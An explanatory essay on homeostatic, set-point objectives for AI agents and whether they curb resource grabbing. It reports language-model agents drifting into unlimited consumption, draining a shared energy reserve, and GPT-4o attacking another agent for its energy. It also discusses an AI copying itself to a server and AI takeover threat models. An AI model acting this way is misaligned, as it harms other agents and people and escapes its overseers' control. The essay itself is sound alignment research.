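# Homeostatic objectives and resource sharing among AI agents

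## Objectives that can be met and objectives that cannot

A homeostatic objective is a goal of keeping some quantity near a target, with penalties for both too much and too little. Some AI safety researchers, most fully Roland Pihlakas, have proposed giving artificial agents such objectives instead of goals under which more is always better. One hope is that agents with limited needs would leave resources for others and cooperate more readily.

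Two agents might share a five-by-five grid with a single food tile, where only one can eat at a time. The food never runs out, so an agent can deprive the other only by occupying the tile. One agent gets there first and eats until it is full. It might then leave, keep eating, or stay where it is because nothing in its objective gives it a reason to move. What it does depends a good deal on whether its objective has a point at which the agent is full, and many objectives have no such point. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) includes a similar scenario in its benchmark, a set of standard tests for AI agents.

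### Set points in bodies and in formulas

Living bodies keep internal quantities such as temperature, blood sugar, salt and water within narrow ranges. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis. Some of it is automatic, such as shivering in the cold, and some takes behaviour, such as looking for water when thirsty. Deviation in either direction does harm. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the example of a body that has warmed past 45°C and can never return to normal. The set point of such a quantity is its target value, or the middle of its target range.

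Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, carry the idea over to AI with a short formula. For each objective, take the distance between the actual value x and the set point s, square it, and multiply by a weight w for the importance of that objective. The agent's score is minus the sum:

U = −[w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …]

The best possible score is zero, and the agent reaches it when every quantity sits at its set point.

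Squaring makes large deviations count for much more than small ones. Suppose an agent weights food and water equally and is four units short of food and one unit short of water. Its score is −(16 + 1) = −17. A unit of food would raise the score by 7 and a unit of water by only 1, so the agent should get food first. After three units of food, the two shortages are equal, and water matters just as much. A surplus of food cannot make up for missing water, because the surplus also lowers the score. If the score were food plus water, the agent could collect whichever was nearer and ignore the other.

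The square is one choice among several, and some designs use a target range instead of a single point. In Pihlakas's benchmark, the penalty applies only when the food in an agent's body falls below a lower threshold or rises above an upper one. Between the thresholds, another unit of food is worth nothing as far as the penalty goes, so the agent has no reason to take or refuse it. Above the upper threshold, the agent has a reason to refuse it. Satiation covers both cases, since it is the state in which one more unit of a resource has zero or negative value to the agent.

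### Three ways to value the same food

The difference between objectives that can be met and objectives that cannot is easiest to see with a single resource. Let x be the number of units of food an agent has eaten, and let u(x) be the value the agent's objective assigns to that amount. The value of the fifth unit, for example, is u(5) − u(4).

| Value curve | 5th unit | 10th unit | 15th unit | Where the agent stops |
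|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: u = x | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nowhere |
| Concave: u = ln(1 + x) | 0.182 | 0.095 | 0.065 | Nowhere, if eating costs nothing |
| Set-point: u = −(x − 10)² | 11 | 1 | −9 | At 10 units |

The scale of u is arbitrary, so the signs and trends matter more than the sizes of the numbers when comparing rows. On the linear curve, the fifteenth unit adds as much as the fifth. On the concave curve, each unit adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, but it always adds something. Only the set-point curve turns downward, with the tenth unit adding 1 and the eleventh subtracting 1.

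The last two curves lead to different behavior when eating takes a little effort. If the effort offsets 0.1 of each unit's value, the concave agent stops after nine units, because the tenth would add only 0.095. If it offsets only 0.01, the same agent eats 99 units. The set-point agent stops at ten in both cases. The concave agent's stopping point therefore depends on the effort required and rises without limit as that effort approaches zero, whereas the set-point agent's stopping point is part of its objective.

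A maximizer here is an agent for which more of the target quantity is always better. The linear agent, which values every additional unit equally, and the concave agent are both maximizers. The set-point agent is a maximizer only in the broad sense used in decision theory, because it chooses whatever gives it the highest u but does not maximize food.

A satiable agent is one whose objectives can all be met with a finite amount of resources. Several of Pihlakas's environments combine set points for food and drink with gold coins that the agent can collect without limit. An agent with both kinds of goal is not satiable, even if it needs little food and drink. A ceiling on total value does not make an agent satiable either. If the value of x units of food is u = 1 − e^(−x), the total never reaches 1, but every further unit adds a little, so the agent would never turn down more food.

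Pihlakas assigns set points mainly to biological final goals, which have natural limits. He assigns diminishing returns to business and instrumental goals such as money, which an agent can accumulate before it is needed.

### Rewards for reducing a drive

A value curve describes what an agent should end up with. To train the agent to get there, researchers often use reinforcement learning. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

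Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer does so from outside. Keramati and Gutkin, whose subject was animal motivation, derived the reward from the state of the body. They define a drive D, a number that measures how far the internal state is from its set points. The drive is zero at the set points and grows with distance from them. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action lowers the drive:

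r = β(D before − D after)

The constant β only sets the scale. The 2014 version leaves it out, but Yoshida and Man (2025) include it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, a portion of food adds 0.1, and β is 100. Ignoring the small amount of energy burned at each step, an agent that eats at an energy of −0.2 lowers its drive from 0.04 to 0.01 and earns a reward of 3. An agent that eats the same portion at an energy of 0 raises its drive from 0 to 0.01 and earns −1. The reward is zero at −0.05, where the portion carries the agent as far past the set point as it had been short of it. With portions of fixed size, satiation therefore begins half a portion before the set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes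 the same reversal in animals, where a quantity of nutrient that rewards a hungry organism penalizes an overfed one.

Rewarding a fall in drive is not obviously the same as rewarding a low drive. An agent might let itself go hungry for the sake of the large reward that comes with the next meal. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this does not pay as long as the agent discounts the future. Going hungry costs reward now, and the meal repays it only later, at a discount. Written out in separate time steps, with β = 1, the total discounted reward comes to

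D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start, which the agent cannot change. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore the policy with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. Without discounting the result fails. Every rise in the drive cancels against a later fall, only the beginning and the end of the path count, and an agent could starve itself nearly to death and recover at no loss.

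They also compared the model with older experiments in which thirsty animals used a key to get water. The simulated agents pecked more often as they learned what the key delivered, then less often as their internal state neared the set point. When half of each delivery bypassed the mouth and went straight to the stomach, they pecked more slowly but stopped at the same total amount of water. The animals also stopped according to how much water they had received, whatever the route. This agreement is good evidence that a drive of this form captures how thirst ends, at least for one animal with one need.

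Satiation is temporary. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, each step uses 0.003 of energy, so a portion of food lasts about 33 steps. Pihlakas and Three Laws describe rate-limited objectives and give the example of the human need for novelty, which a person can satisfy for a day but will feel again the next. Such an agent needs a finite amount over any given period, but the total keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

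### Several agents and a shared stock

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in one environment, and each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. On the grid with one food tile, the reward available to the waiting agent depends on when its neighbour moves off the tile. Because each agent's behaviour changes as it learns, a policy that once worked for the other may stop working.

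The drive D depends only on the agent's own internal state, so adding a second agent does not by itself add anything to it. The reward for staying on the tile is the same whether the neighbour is starving or has just eaten. Under this formula, if a satiated agent leaves room for others, it does so only because it has no further use for the food.

It also matters what the agents share. On the single tile they share access, so one agent's meal delays the other's but takes nothing from it. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground or a well, is a stock that many can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces for the others. The food in Food Sustainability, another of Pihlakas's environments, could become such a resource if several agents shared it. Food tiles regrow in random places, more slowly when few are left and not at all once the last one is gone, so an agent that eats too fast destroys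 its own future supply. With several agents, another may take the food that one leaves before the supply can regrow, and stepping aside is no longer enough to keep them all fed.

### Where the proposal comes from

Self-regulating machines are much older than the worry about AI safety. The British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby described his homeostats in the early 1950s. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) describes them as general-purpose learning machines for keeping essential variables stable, and notes that they could not scale up because they searched for their settings at random. Keramati and Gutkin first published their drive-reduction reward in 2011, as a theory of how animals learn.

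Pihlakas, an independent researcher, brought homeostasis to AI safety in a 2017 blog post, "Making AI less dangerous: Using homeostasis-based goal structures". A year later he proposed a project on whether homeostatic agents would let people correct and interrupt them. In 2021 and 2022 he co-wrote posts about agents with several objectives at once.

The benchmark paper appeared in 2024 and is still a working paper. Joel Pyykkö co-authored its first four versions. Pihlakas is the only author of the fifth, dated 27 November 2025, and thanks Pyykkö there for his early contributions. The post with the squared-distance formula, published on 12 January 2025, condenses three of Pihlakas's older blog posts for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is much discussed. The post's listed co-author, Three Laws, is a research collective that works on homeostasis and balancing objectives,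 with Pihlakas as its contact.

In a research agenda that followed on 28 December 2025, Pihlakas asks for AI systems trained on two principles, moderation and balancing. Moderation means that an agent recognizes when it has enough and actively avoids having too much. Balancing means preferring middling results on all objectives to extreme results on a few.

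## The argument that agents with limited needs leave resources for others

Pihlakas expects agents that follow both principles, moderation and balancing, to get along better with one another and with people. A homeostatic agent does not get unlimited reward from capturing every resource, so he thinks it is less likely to become power-hungry. He expects it to turn to its other goals once it has enough of one thing, and to settle into an equilibrium that is easier to share with others. If each AI instead pursues a single objective without limit, he expects competition to escalate until even minor tasks lead AIs to seize resources.

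The argument that agents with limited needs leave resources for others is still a hypothesis. Pihlakas describes the single-agent tests in his benchmark as proto-cooperative because they check for habits, such as not being greedy, that may later support cooperation. In his list of what each part of the benchmark should teach, homeostasis teaches an agent not to be greedy, while a separate item, sharing, teaches it to cooperate.

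### Utility monsters

Pihlakas also hypothesizes that homeostasis removes the motives that lead to utility monsters. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The monster gains far more from each resource than anyone else loses by giving it up, so utilitarianism seems to require giving it everything. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that a reward that rises up to a target and falls beyond it works against utility monsters, because it leaves the agent nothing to maximize without bound.

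Suppose a utilitarian has 100 units to divide between two agents. An ordinary agent gets a value of 1 from each unit and a monster gets 100, so the monster should receive all of them. If both agents instead have a set point of 10, and the penalty for the monster's deviations is 100 times as heavy, the best division gives each agent 10 units and leaves 80 unused. The set point limits how much the monster can claim, though the monster still has priority when supplies are short. With only 15 units, it would get about 9.95 and the ordinary agent about 5.05.

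A utilitarian would give resources to Nozick's utility monster even if it were not greedy. Pihlakas applies the term more loosely to the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. A set point helps in both cases, because it limits how much Nozick's monster can gain and removes the paperclip maximizer's motive to make more paperclips once it has enough.

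Homeostatic objectives help less when a need cannot be satisfied. The squared-distance formula limits how high the agent's score can go, but not how low. An objective that the agent cannot reach always stays furthest from its target, so the agent keeps putting effort into it. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* calls this a negative utility monster and suggests triage, meaning that the agent sometimes has to give up such an objective.

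### Five premises

Pihlakas does not lay out the route from limited needs to cooperation step by step. It takes five premises:

1. The agent needs a finite amount.
2. It stops acquiring once it has that amount.
3. What it leaves is open to others.
4. The total is enough for everyone.
5. Leaving resources for others makes cooperation more likely.

Something close to the first four appears in John Locke's argument about property in the *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke wanted to explain how people could come to own parts of a world that God had given to everyone in common. He argued that people may take what they can use before it spoils, and that this does no harm to the rest, because nobody can use more than a small part and plenty remains. Someone who takes a long drink from a river, for example, leaves a whole river for the next person. Locke concluded that there was at first "little room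 for Quarrels" over property.

Locke's limit on property was partly moral, because a person who let fruit rot broke the law of nature and took what belonged to others. If the argument works, a homeostatic agent needs no such law, because it leaves fruit that it has no use for.

### Two agents and a stock of 100 units

Two agents take turns drawing one unit at a time from a stock of 100, and each can take up to 60. The value curves are the linear, logarithmic and set-point ones from the earlier food example.

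Two agents share a stock of 100 units, and each can carry up to 60. If their utility is linear (u = x), they both take as much as they can, so they empty the stock and end up with 50 each. If their utility is logarithmic (u = ln(1 + x)), the fiftieth unit still adds about 0.02, so they also empty the stock if taking units carries no penalty. Agents with a set point of 10 take 20 units between them and leave 80.

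With a penalty of 0.05 for every unit taken, a linear agent still gains 0.95 from each unit and does not stop. A logarithmic agent stops at 19 units, because before the penalty the nineteenth adds 0.051 and the twentieth would add only 0.049. A set-point agent stops at 9.975 if it can take fractions of a unit, but still takes 10 if it can take only whole units.

| Agents | Each takes when free | Left over | Each takes at 0.05 per unit | Left over |
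|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 50 | 0 | 19 | 62 |
| Set point of 10 | 10 | 80 | 9.975 | 80.05 |

Agents can leave a lot behind without being satiable. With a modest cost per unit, the logarithmic agents leave 62 units. But as in the food example, their restraint depends on the cost, and below about 0.02 per unit they empty the stock again, while the set-point agents would still leave about 80 units. This matters for AI because an agent lowers its own costs as it gets better at acquiring things.

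### Needing a finite amount and stopping there

Many goals have a natural end. A body needs only so much food, and an order for 100 paperclips is complete at 100. But a finite need can still be large. If both agents in the example had a set point of 60, they would want 120 units between them and would empty the stock, just as the linear agents do. The 80 units are left over because the set point is 10, a number that a designer has to choose.

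The premise also has to hold for every goal the agent has. Pihlakas accepts that some instrumental goals, such as accumulating money or building up guarantees against future risks, may have no limit. He expects these goals to become safer alongside homeostatic ones. This is plausible because a large shortage of food carries a heavy squared penalty, while the next coin adds only a little to the score, so a hungry agent will leave the coins and look for food. Once it has eaten, only the coins can raise its score. Pihlakas counts it as an advantage that an agent with enough of one thing turns to its other goals. If one of those goals is open-ended, the agent will keep pursuing it until a need returns.

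Given a finite need, stopping follows from the value curve. Pihlakas writes that a homeostatic agent that has satisfied all its current objectives is content to remain idle. This is simplest when the agent knows how much it has. If it is unsure, or if the amount may change tomorrow, the expected penalty has two parts:

E[(x − s)²] = (E[x] − s)² + Var(x)

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, and Var(x), the variance, measures how widely the possible amounts spread around that average. When an agent's expected amount is exactly on target, the first part is zero. The agent can still improve its score by reducing the second part, for example by guarding its food supply.

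A reader of the post raised a related objection. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and finds all effort slightly unpleasant, would not build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy itself there without the dislike of effort, and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that making the copy would still have a downside for the AI, because it would be answerable for whatever the copy did. He added that a powerful agent should have many objectives, and that a fortress that consumed too much would harm some of them. He regards homeostasis as necessary for a safe agent, but not sufficient. His reply works when the damage affects another of the agent's objectives, but it gives no protection against damage that falls only on others unless the designer has made avoiding that damage an objective.

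Another practical question is whether an agent will respect a target it is given. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest version, a model had to keep a level near a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to consume. Random changes between −5 and +3 lowered the level by an average of one unit per step, so the model needed to consume about one unit per step to hold it steady.

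The models earned one point for each unit they consumed. If the level rose more than 10 above the target, they lost ten points for every unit above it, including the first 10. They could see their rewards and the whole history of the run. Across these and similar tasks, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into patterns such as consuming without limit or looking after one objective and neglecting the other. They could do nothing when that was best if they had a single level to maintain, but they had trouble doing so with two.

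The experiment had ten runs per model, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs. It shows that a model can understand a target and still fail to keep to it, but it is not enough to estimate how often current models would do the same.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably produce agents that stop consuming when they have enough, either. Pihlakas tested several standard learning algorithms on a grid where an agent was rewarded for keeping its food level within a healthy range. When the layout changed between runs, a program with handwritten rules averaged 8.20 and an agent that moved at random averaged −90.75. None of the trained agents did noticeably better than random. They failed to keep their food level within the range, but overeating may not have been the main fault, because the averages combine the penalties for too much food and too little.

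An agent in a group can also have a fixed need and still have a reason to take more. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes language-model agents with a fixed demand for energy, a private battery and access to a shared reserve. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce its future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to cooperate or protect it. The agents took so much that they worked against their own interests. The prompt also included an instruction to keep useful charge for later rounds, so how much they had reason to take did not depend only on their current demand.

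### What remains, and whether it is enough

Locke wrote that a person who leaves as much as another can use does as good as take nothing at all. This is true if the other person can reach what remains. On the grid with a single food tile, a full agent that stays put blocks its neighbour as completely as a greedy one would. Idleness makes this more likely, and the Food Sharing test in Pihlakas's benchmark penalises movement, which gives a full agent a small reason to stay where it is. An agent that fences off a common supply to secure its own share creates the same problem on a larger scale.

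So the premise that the remainder is open to others holds only if an agent that has stopped consuming also gets out of the way, or if others can reach the resource while the agent stays where it is. Locke's river meets the second condition. So does the stock in the 100-unit example, because two agents can draw on it without standing in the same spot.

Whether there is enough for everyone depends on the world and the number of agents in it, so a designer can't guarantee it through the design of an agent. If each agent has a set point of 10, a stock of 100 units is enough for ten agents but not for eleven. Locke thought the world had enough land for twice its inhabitants, or would have had if people had not invented money. People have little reason to gather more food than they can use before it rots, but gold keeps, so they began to want larger possessions than they could use. An AI that met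 its bodily needs in moderation but collected money without limit would raise the same problem.

Some needs concern a condition that agents share, rather than a quantity they can divide, so it makes no sense to ask whether there is enough for everyone. Suppose two agents share a room, one with a set point of 18°C and the other with a set point of 22°C. No temperature satisfies both, however much fuel they have. At 20°C, each is two degrees from its target, so one has a reason to turn the heating down and the other has a reason to turn it up.

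*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* lists this kind of interference between agents' set points as an open problem. It suggests that the solution is likely a system of authorization and rank, with ways to hold those at the top accountable when a subordinate system does something unsafe. Such a system would be an institution added from outside, since the set points themselves do not provide it.

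### From non-interference to cooperation

Suppose that all these conditions hold: needs are finite, the agents stop, what they leave is accessible, and there is enough. If agent number i needs sᵢ units and the stock is R, then

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ R

and every agent can reach its set point. It makes no difference who arrives first. Each agent does best by taking what it needs, whatever it believes about the others. The outcome is non-interference under abundance, and for anyone who worries about AI systems that take everything, it would be a very good outcome. Linear agents would not produce it with the same stock.

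Agents that leave resources for others because their own needs are limited are cooperating very little. Cooperation usually means coordinating, keeping an agreement or giving something up to get a better result together. Here each agent does what it would do if it did not know about the others. The premise that leaving resources makes cooperation more likely therefore needs a separate argument that covers cases where the agents do need to reach an agreement.

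The best argument starts from what the agents would gain by fighting. Suppose an agent could fight for a stock of 100 units, with an even chance of winning all of it or getting nothing. To a linear agent, which values every unit equally, the fight is worth 50 units, so it would accept a peaceful share only if it were larger than that. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same calculation for an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, which would refuse any offer of less than half of it.

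A logarithmic agent would settle for anything above 9.05 units. For an agent with a set point of 10, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −100, so a fight with even odds is worth −50. It would prefer a peaceful share of three units, which is worth −49. If it can have 10 units without a fight, it has no reason to fight for more, whatever the odds. Others can therefore avoid a fight with this agent by giving up very little, and they can more easily make an offer that it will believe.

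This holds only while the agent is reasonably well supplied. If its peaceful share were two units, worth −64, it would prefer to fight. A squared penalty makes an agent cautious near its set point and willing to take large risks far below it. The stakes are low because the agent's needs are nearly met, so having a set point is not enough by itself.

Satiable agents also have less reason to act before a rival does. Suppose one agent can carry off its whole load before the other arrives. If both are linear, the first gets 60 units and the second gets 40. Each therefore has reason to hurry and to fear that the other will too, and that fear can cause a conflict neither wanted.

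If two agents draw in turn on a pool of 100 units and both have a set point of 10, the first leaves 90 for the second. If the first instead has a linear objective and takes 60, the remaining 40 are still more than the second needs. The set-point agent loses nothing by coming second, so it has no reason to exclude or disable the other agent in advance. If the other agent knows this, it has less reason to treat the set-point agent as a threat.

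Limited needs also make it easier to take turns. If portions lasted about 33 steps, as in Yoshida and Man's simulation, two agents sharing one feeding place would need it for only about two steps in every 33 between them, so they would seldom clash. Linear agents would both gain from using the place at every step, so every turn for one would be a loss for the other.

When two satiable agents want to eat at the same moment, the drive formula gives a rough measure of how much each loses by waiting. With the squared drive and the scale of β = 100 from that simulation, an agent with an energy of −0.05 loses about 0.03 by waiting one more step, while an agent at −0.5 loses about 0.3, ten times as much. If the hungrier agent eats first, the other loses very little and the combined loss stays low. Neither agent would lose much by following such a rule, since each would sometimes be the hungrier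 one.

It is therefore reasonable to expect fewer fights between satiable agents, at least where there is enough for both and each knows the other is satiable. The second condition is demanding. In the example, the set-point agent could safely go second because no rival could take more than 60 of the 100 units. If a rival could carry all 100, the agent would need to know whether that rival was satiable too. If it could not find out, it would have a reason to get there first, even if both wanted only 10 units.

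The absence of conflict also doesn't guarantee that agents will use available resources well. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 language-model agents and two services, A and B, that could complete their jobs. At one stage the experiment sent one agent to A, where its job succeeded, and 11 to B, where only two did, leaving nine agents with unfinished jobs. In one condition, sharing the news about A raised the rate at which agents chose it by 68.5 percentage points with one model and 75 with another.

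The agents learned from the news whether A worked, but not which of them should go there. When all nine chose A, they completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen independently at random with the best odds. If they had known the capacities and how many agents there were, they could have reached an equilibrium by each choosing A with probability 0.81, completing 7.29 jobs on average. None of these agents needed to hoard anything, but they left capacity unused because they had no way to divide themselves between the two services. Agents with limited needs could make the same mistake when faced with several half-full stocks.

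*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) raises a more general doubt. It describes cooperation as equilibrium selection, the process by which agents settle on one of several stable ways of behaving together, and argues that an AI has to take part in that process. An AI whose training treats the world as a fixed, outside source of feedback is unlikely to do so, however capable it is. A homeostatic agent could easily be such an AI, because the basic drive formula doesn't include other agents. Limited needs change what the agent wants from its neighbours, but they don't enable it to reach an arrangement with them.

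Pihlakas himself hopes for more than this, namely agents that yield when another agent's needs become more urgent. To do that on the food tile, an agent has to detect that its neighbour is hungrier and have some reason to act on it. An agent that is nearly full loses little by yielding, but being nearly full provides neither the information nor the reason. Yoshida and Man add a reason directly by making a partner's shortage part of the agent's own homeostatic error, as does *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026).

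## Why agents with limited needs may still take more and compete

Two agents with a set point of 10 units each need only 20 units of a 100-unit stock, but 20 such agents need 200. If they divide the stock equally, each gets 5 units, half of what it needs. Each agent's need is still limited, but every unit it takes now leaves less for others that are below their set points.

### Shortage

With the value curve u = −(x − 10)², an agent with no food gains 19 from its first unit. An agent with 5 units gains 9 from the next, and the tenth unit adds only 1. A linear agent gains 1 from every unit, however much it has.

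Whether a set-point agent below its target competes harder than a linear agent depends on how the designer weights their objectives. If the designer multiplies the set-point penalty by 0.05, the first unit is worth 0.95 to the set-point agent and slightly more to the linear agent. Whatever the weight, the set-point agent values the first unit 19 times as much as the tenth, so it values an extra unit more when it has less, while the linear agent values every unit equally.

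The same curve also gives agents below their set points a reason to share. Suppose two of them have 5 units each and could fight over all 10. Keeping 5 is worth −25, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −100, so an agent would fight only if its chance of winning were above 75%. A linear agent would fight at anything above 50%. Evenly matched set-point agents should therefore avoid fighting even when both have too little. A much stronger agent has no such reason to share, because taking its neighbour's 5 units gains it 25, and the neighbour's loss of 75 does not appear in its objective.

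Unreachable set points make shortages worse. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* describes a "negative utility monster" inside a single agent. The same problem can arise between agents, because the penalties grow without limit as an agent gets further from its set point. Suppose two agents share 30 units of food, one has a set point of 10 and the other 100, and whichever is further from its set point always eats first. The second agent eats all 30 units and is still 70 short, while the first gets nothing. A planner minimising the sum of their squared penalties would divide the food the same way. To prevent this, someone has to cap what an agent can claim or decide which needs to give up on.

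### Desperation and risk

Biologists have long studied whether hunger makes animals take risks. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain the best-known prediction, the energy-budget rule, with a small bird in winter. The bird needs enough reserves by dusk to survive the night. It can feed in two places that offer the same average amount of food, one steadily and the other unpredictably. It should choose the steady place if the average will get it through the night, and the unpredictable one if it will not. For example, a bird that needs 10 units will die if it feeds at a place that always gives 8, but has a 50% chance of surviving at one that gives either 4 or 12 with equal probability.

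The rule has not held up well in experiments. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the animals' energy budget. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent to risk and mice deprived of food or water avoided it, which is nearly the reverse of the prediction. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided risk when food patches were close together. When the patches were far apart, they shifted in the predicted direction, but only as far as indifference. Houston and Rosenström add that some of the experimenters' predictions may have been wrong, because animals evolved for more complicated environments than a laboratory.

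Even in theory, the rule depends on a threshold between surviving and dying, which a squared penalty lacks. For an agent with a set point of 10, a certain 8 units scores −4, while an even chance of 4 or 12 units has an expected score of −20. Variance lowers the expected score by the same amount however hungry the agent is, so it never prefers the riskier of two options with the same average. This is consistent with the agent that would rather fight over 100 units than accept a peaceful share of two, because the fight offered it far more food on average.

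But an artificial agent may well have a threshold, such as a flat battery or a budget below which its operator shuts it down. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) models agents that suffer an extra loss if their resources fall below a fixed level. At each step, an agent can forage alone and break even, cooperate for a modest gain, or try to exploit a cooperating group. With the default settings, exploiting has a two-thirds chance of gaining 5 units and a one-third chance of losing 10, so the average gain is zero.

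Agents near or below the threshold still did best by exploiting others. Doubling the punishment to 20 hardly changed this, because an agent that was going to end up below the threshold anyway had little more to lose. A few desperate agents could also stop a whole population from cooperating. In simulated populations of 500 with an average of 5.5 units each, cooperation became almost universal when the standard deviation of resources was 3. When it was 4, enough agents started out desperate that the others stopped trusting anyone and foraged alone.

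These agents are not satiable, since more resources always raise their fitness. But the mechanism depends only on the threshold, so it should also apply to a satiable agent that cannot function below some minimum. Some evidence from people supports it. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports that effect in small experimental societies. In British and French data, *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* finds that poorer people are more likely both to avoid risks that would benefit them on average and to take risks that would harm them on average. The model predicts the first behavior for people just above a threshold and the second for people just below it.

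Language models differ widely in whether they attack or share when food is unavailable. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side on a grid with no food and gave each 20 units of energy. Every step used energy, an agent died when its energy reached zero, and either agent could kill the other and take its energy. The prompt did not mention survival as a goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

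When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The percentages are all consistent with six trials per model, and none of the agents had a homeostatic objective, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a satiable agent would attack. It does show that a starving agent's behavior can depend on the model and the wording of the prompt as much as on the shortage.

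Scarcity does not always make outcomes worse. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to a group of language-model agents, from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models stayed active in every round. In the cooperative setting, two agents gained more energy per unit spent, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

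The most practical response to desperation is to prevent it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended but easily satisfied wants to human hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies try to ensure people can meet their basic needs by cooperating. Developers could likewise satisfy an AI's easily met wants as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. This should work for a set-point agent whose needs are small and whose supplies the developers control, but it cannot provide the 100 units that a group of 20 is missing.

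### Steady needs and a stock that grows back

With a stock that renews itself, agents can have enough today and still be using it up. Suppose a fishing ground can hold at most 100 units of fish, and a stock of S units grows each period by

0.4 · S · (1 − S/100)

Fish stocks grow slowly when few fish are left to breed or when the fishing ground is nearly full. Growth peaks at 10 units a period, when the stock, S, is 50. Each agent needs 4 units a period and has no use for more.

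| Agents and catch | Total catch per period | Stock settles near | Stock collapses if it falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent taking 4 | 4 | 89 | 11 |
| Two agents taking 4 each | 8 | 72 | 28 |
| Three agents taking 4 each | 12 | Never settles | Always collapses |
| Three agents taking 3 each | 9 | 66 | 34 |

With two agents, the stock recovers from any level between 28 and 72, because it regrows by more than the 8 units they take each period. Below about 28, it regrows by less than they take, so it shrinks until it is gone. If a bad season cut it to 25, the agents could keep eating normally for another 12 periods before they ran out.

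Three agents that each insist on 4 units per period always exhaust the stock, because together they take 12 units and it never grows by more than 10. Starting from a full fishing ground, they run out in the 26th period. Until then each agent gets everything it needs and its drive stays at zero, so an agent that looks only at its own internal state has no warning that the stock is running out.

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* says that rate-limited objectives help agents avoid exhausting renewable resources. In this example, that holds for one or two agents. With three, the set point only delays exhaustion, though agents that took as much as they could carry would empty the ground much sooner. The set point limits what each agent catches, but the stock's survival depends on the total catch.

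Three agents could save the stock by taking 3 units each. Each would then have a penalty of 1 per period, compared with 16 once the fish were gone. Because the penalty is squared, small shortfalls add little to it, so an agent that understood how the stock grows and looked far enough ahead should prefer this. But it would do slightly better still by taking 4 while the other two took 3. The total would then be 10, and the stock would fall towards 50, where any bad season would make it collapse. If a second agent also took 4, the stock would collapse even without a bad season.

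Someone therefore has to find out whether a sustainable catch exists and persuade the agents to keep to it. *Draining the Energy Commons* separates these two problems by calculating what a social planner would do, which shows whether sustainable use was still feasible. Rationing also has a drawback. In *Homeotaxis*, Prokopenko, Zeman and Li (2008) studied energy-dependent agents that share a resource. They found that reducing the agents' consumption put them under more stress, while relieving the stress could lead to unrestricted demand. Their system relies on controllers for local groups of agents and a coordinator above the controllers.

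### Reserves for bad times

An agent with a fixed need may still gather more than it can use now, in case supplies fail later. Suppose supplies fail at random in one period out of ten. Without a reserve, the agent has a 10% chance of going hungry in the next period. With one period's food stored, it goes hungry only if supplies fail twice in a row, a 1% chance. With two periods' food, the chance is 0.1%. Each further period's reserve cuts the risk tenfold, but the risk never reaches zero.

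This gives the agent a reason to keep storing food, though usually a weak one. If the agent loses 100 points for each period it goes hungry, the first period's reserve prevents an average loss of 9 points, the second 0.9, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.009. If the agent loses 0.05 points for each period's reserve it stores, it stops after three. If it loses 0.005, it stops after four. In the earlier food example, a tenfold cut in the penalty for eating led the concave agent to eat 99 units instead of 9. The reserve has no limit in principle, but when it protects only against ordinary bad luck, it grows very slowly as the storage penalty falls.

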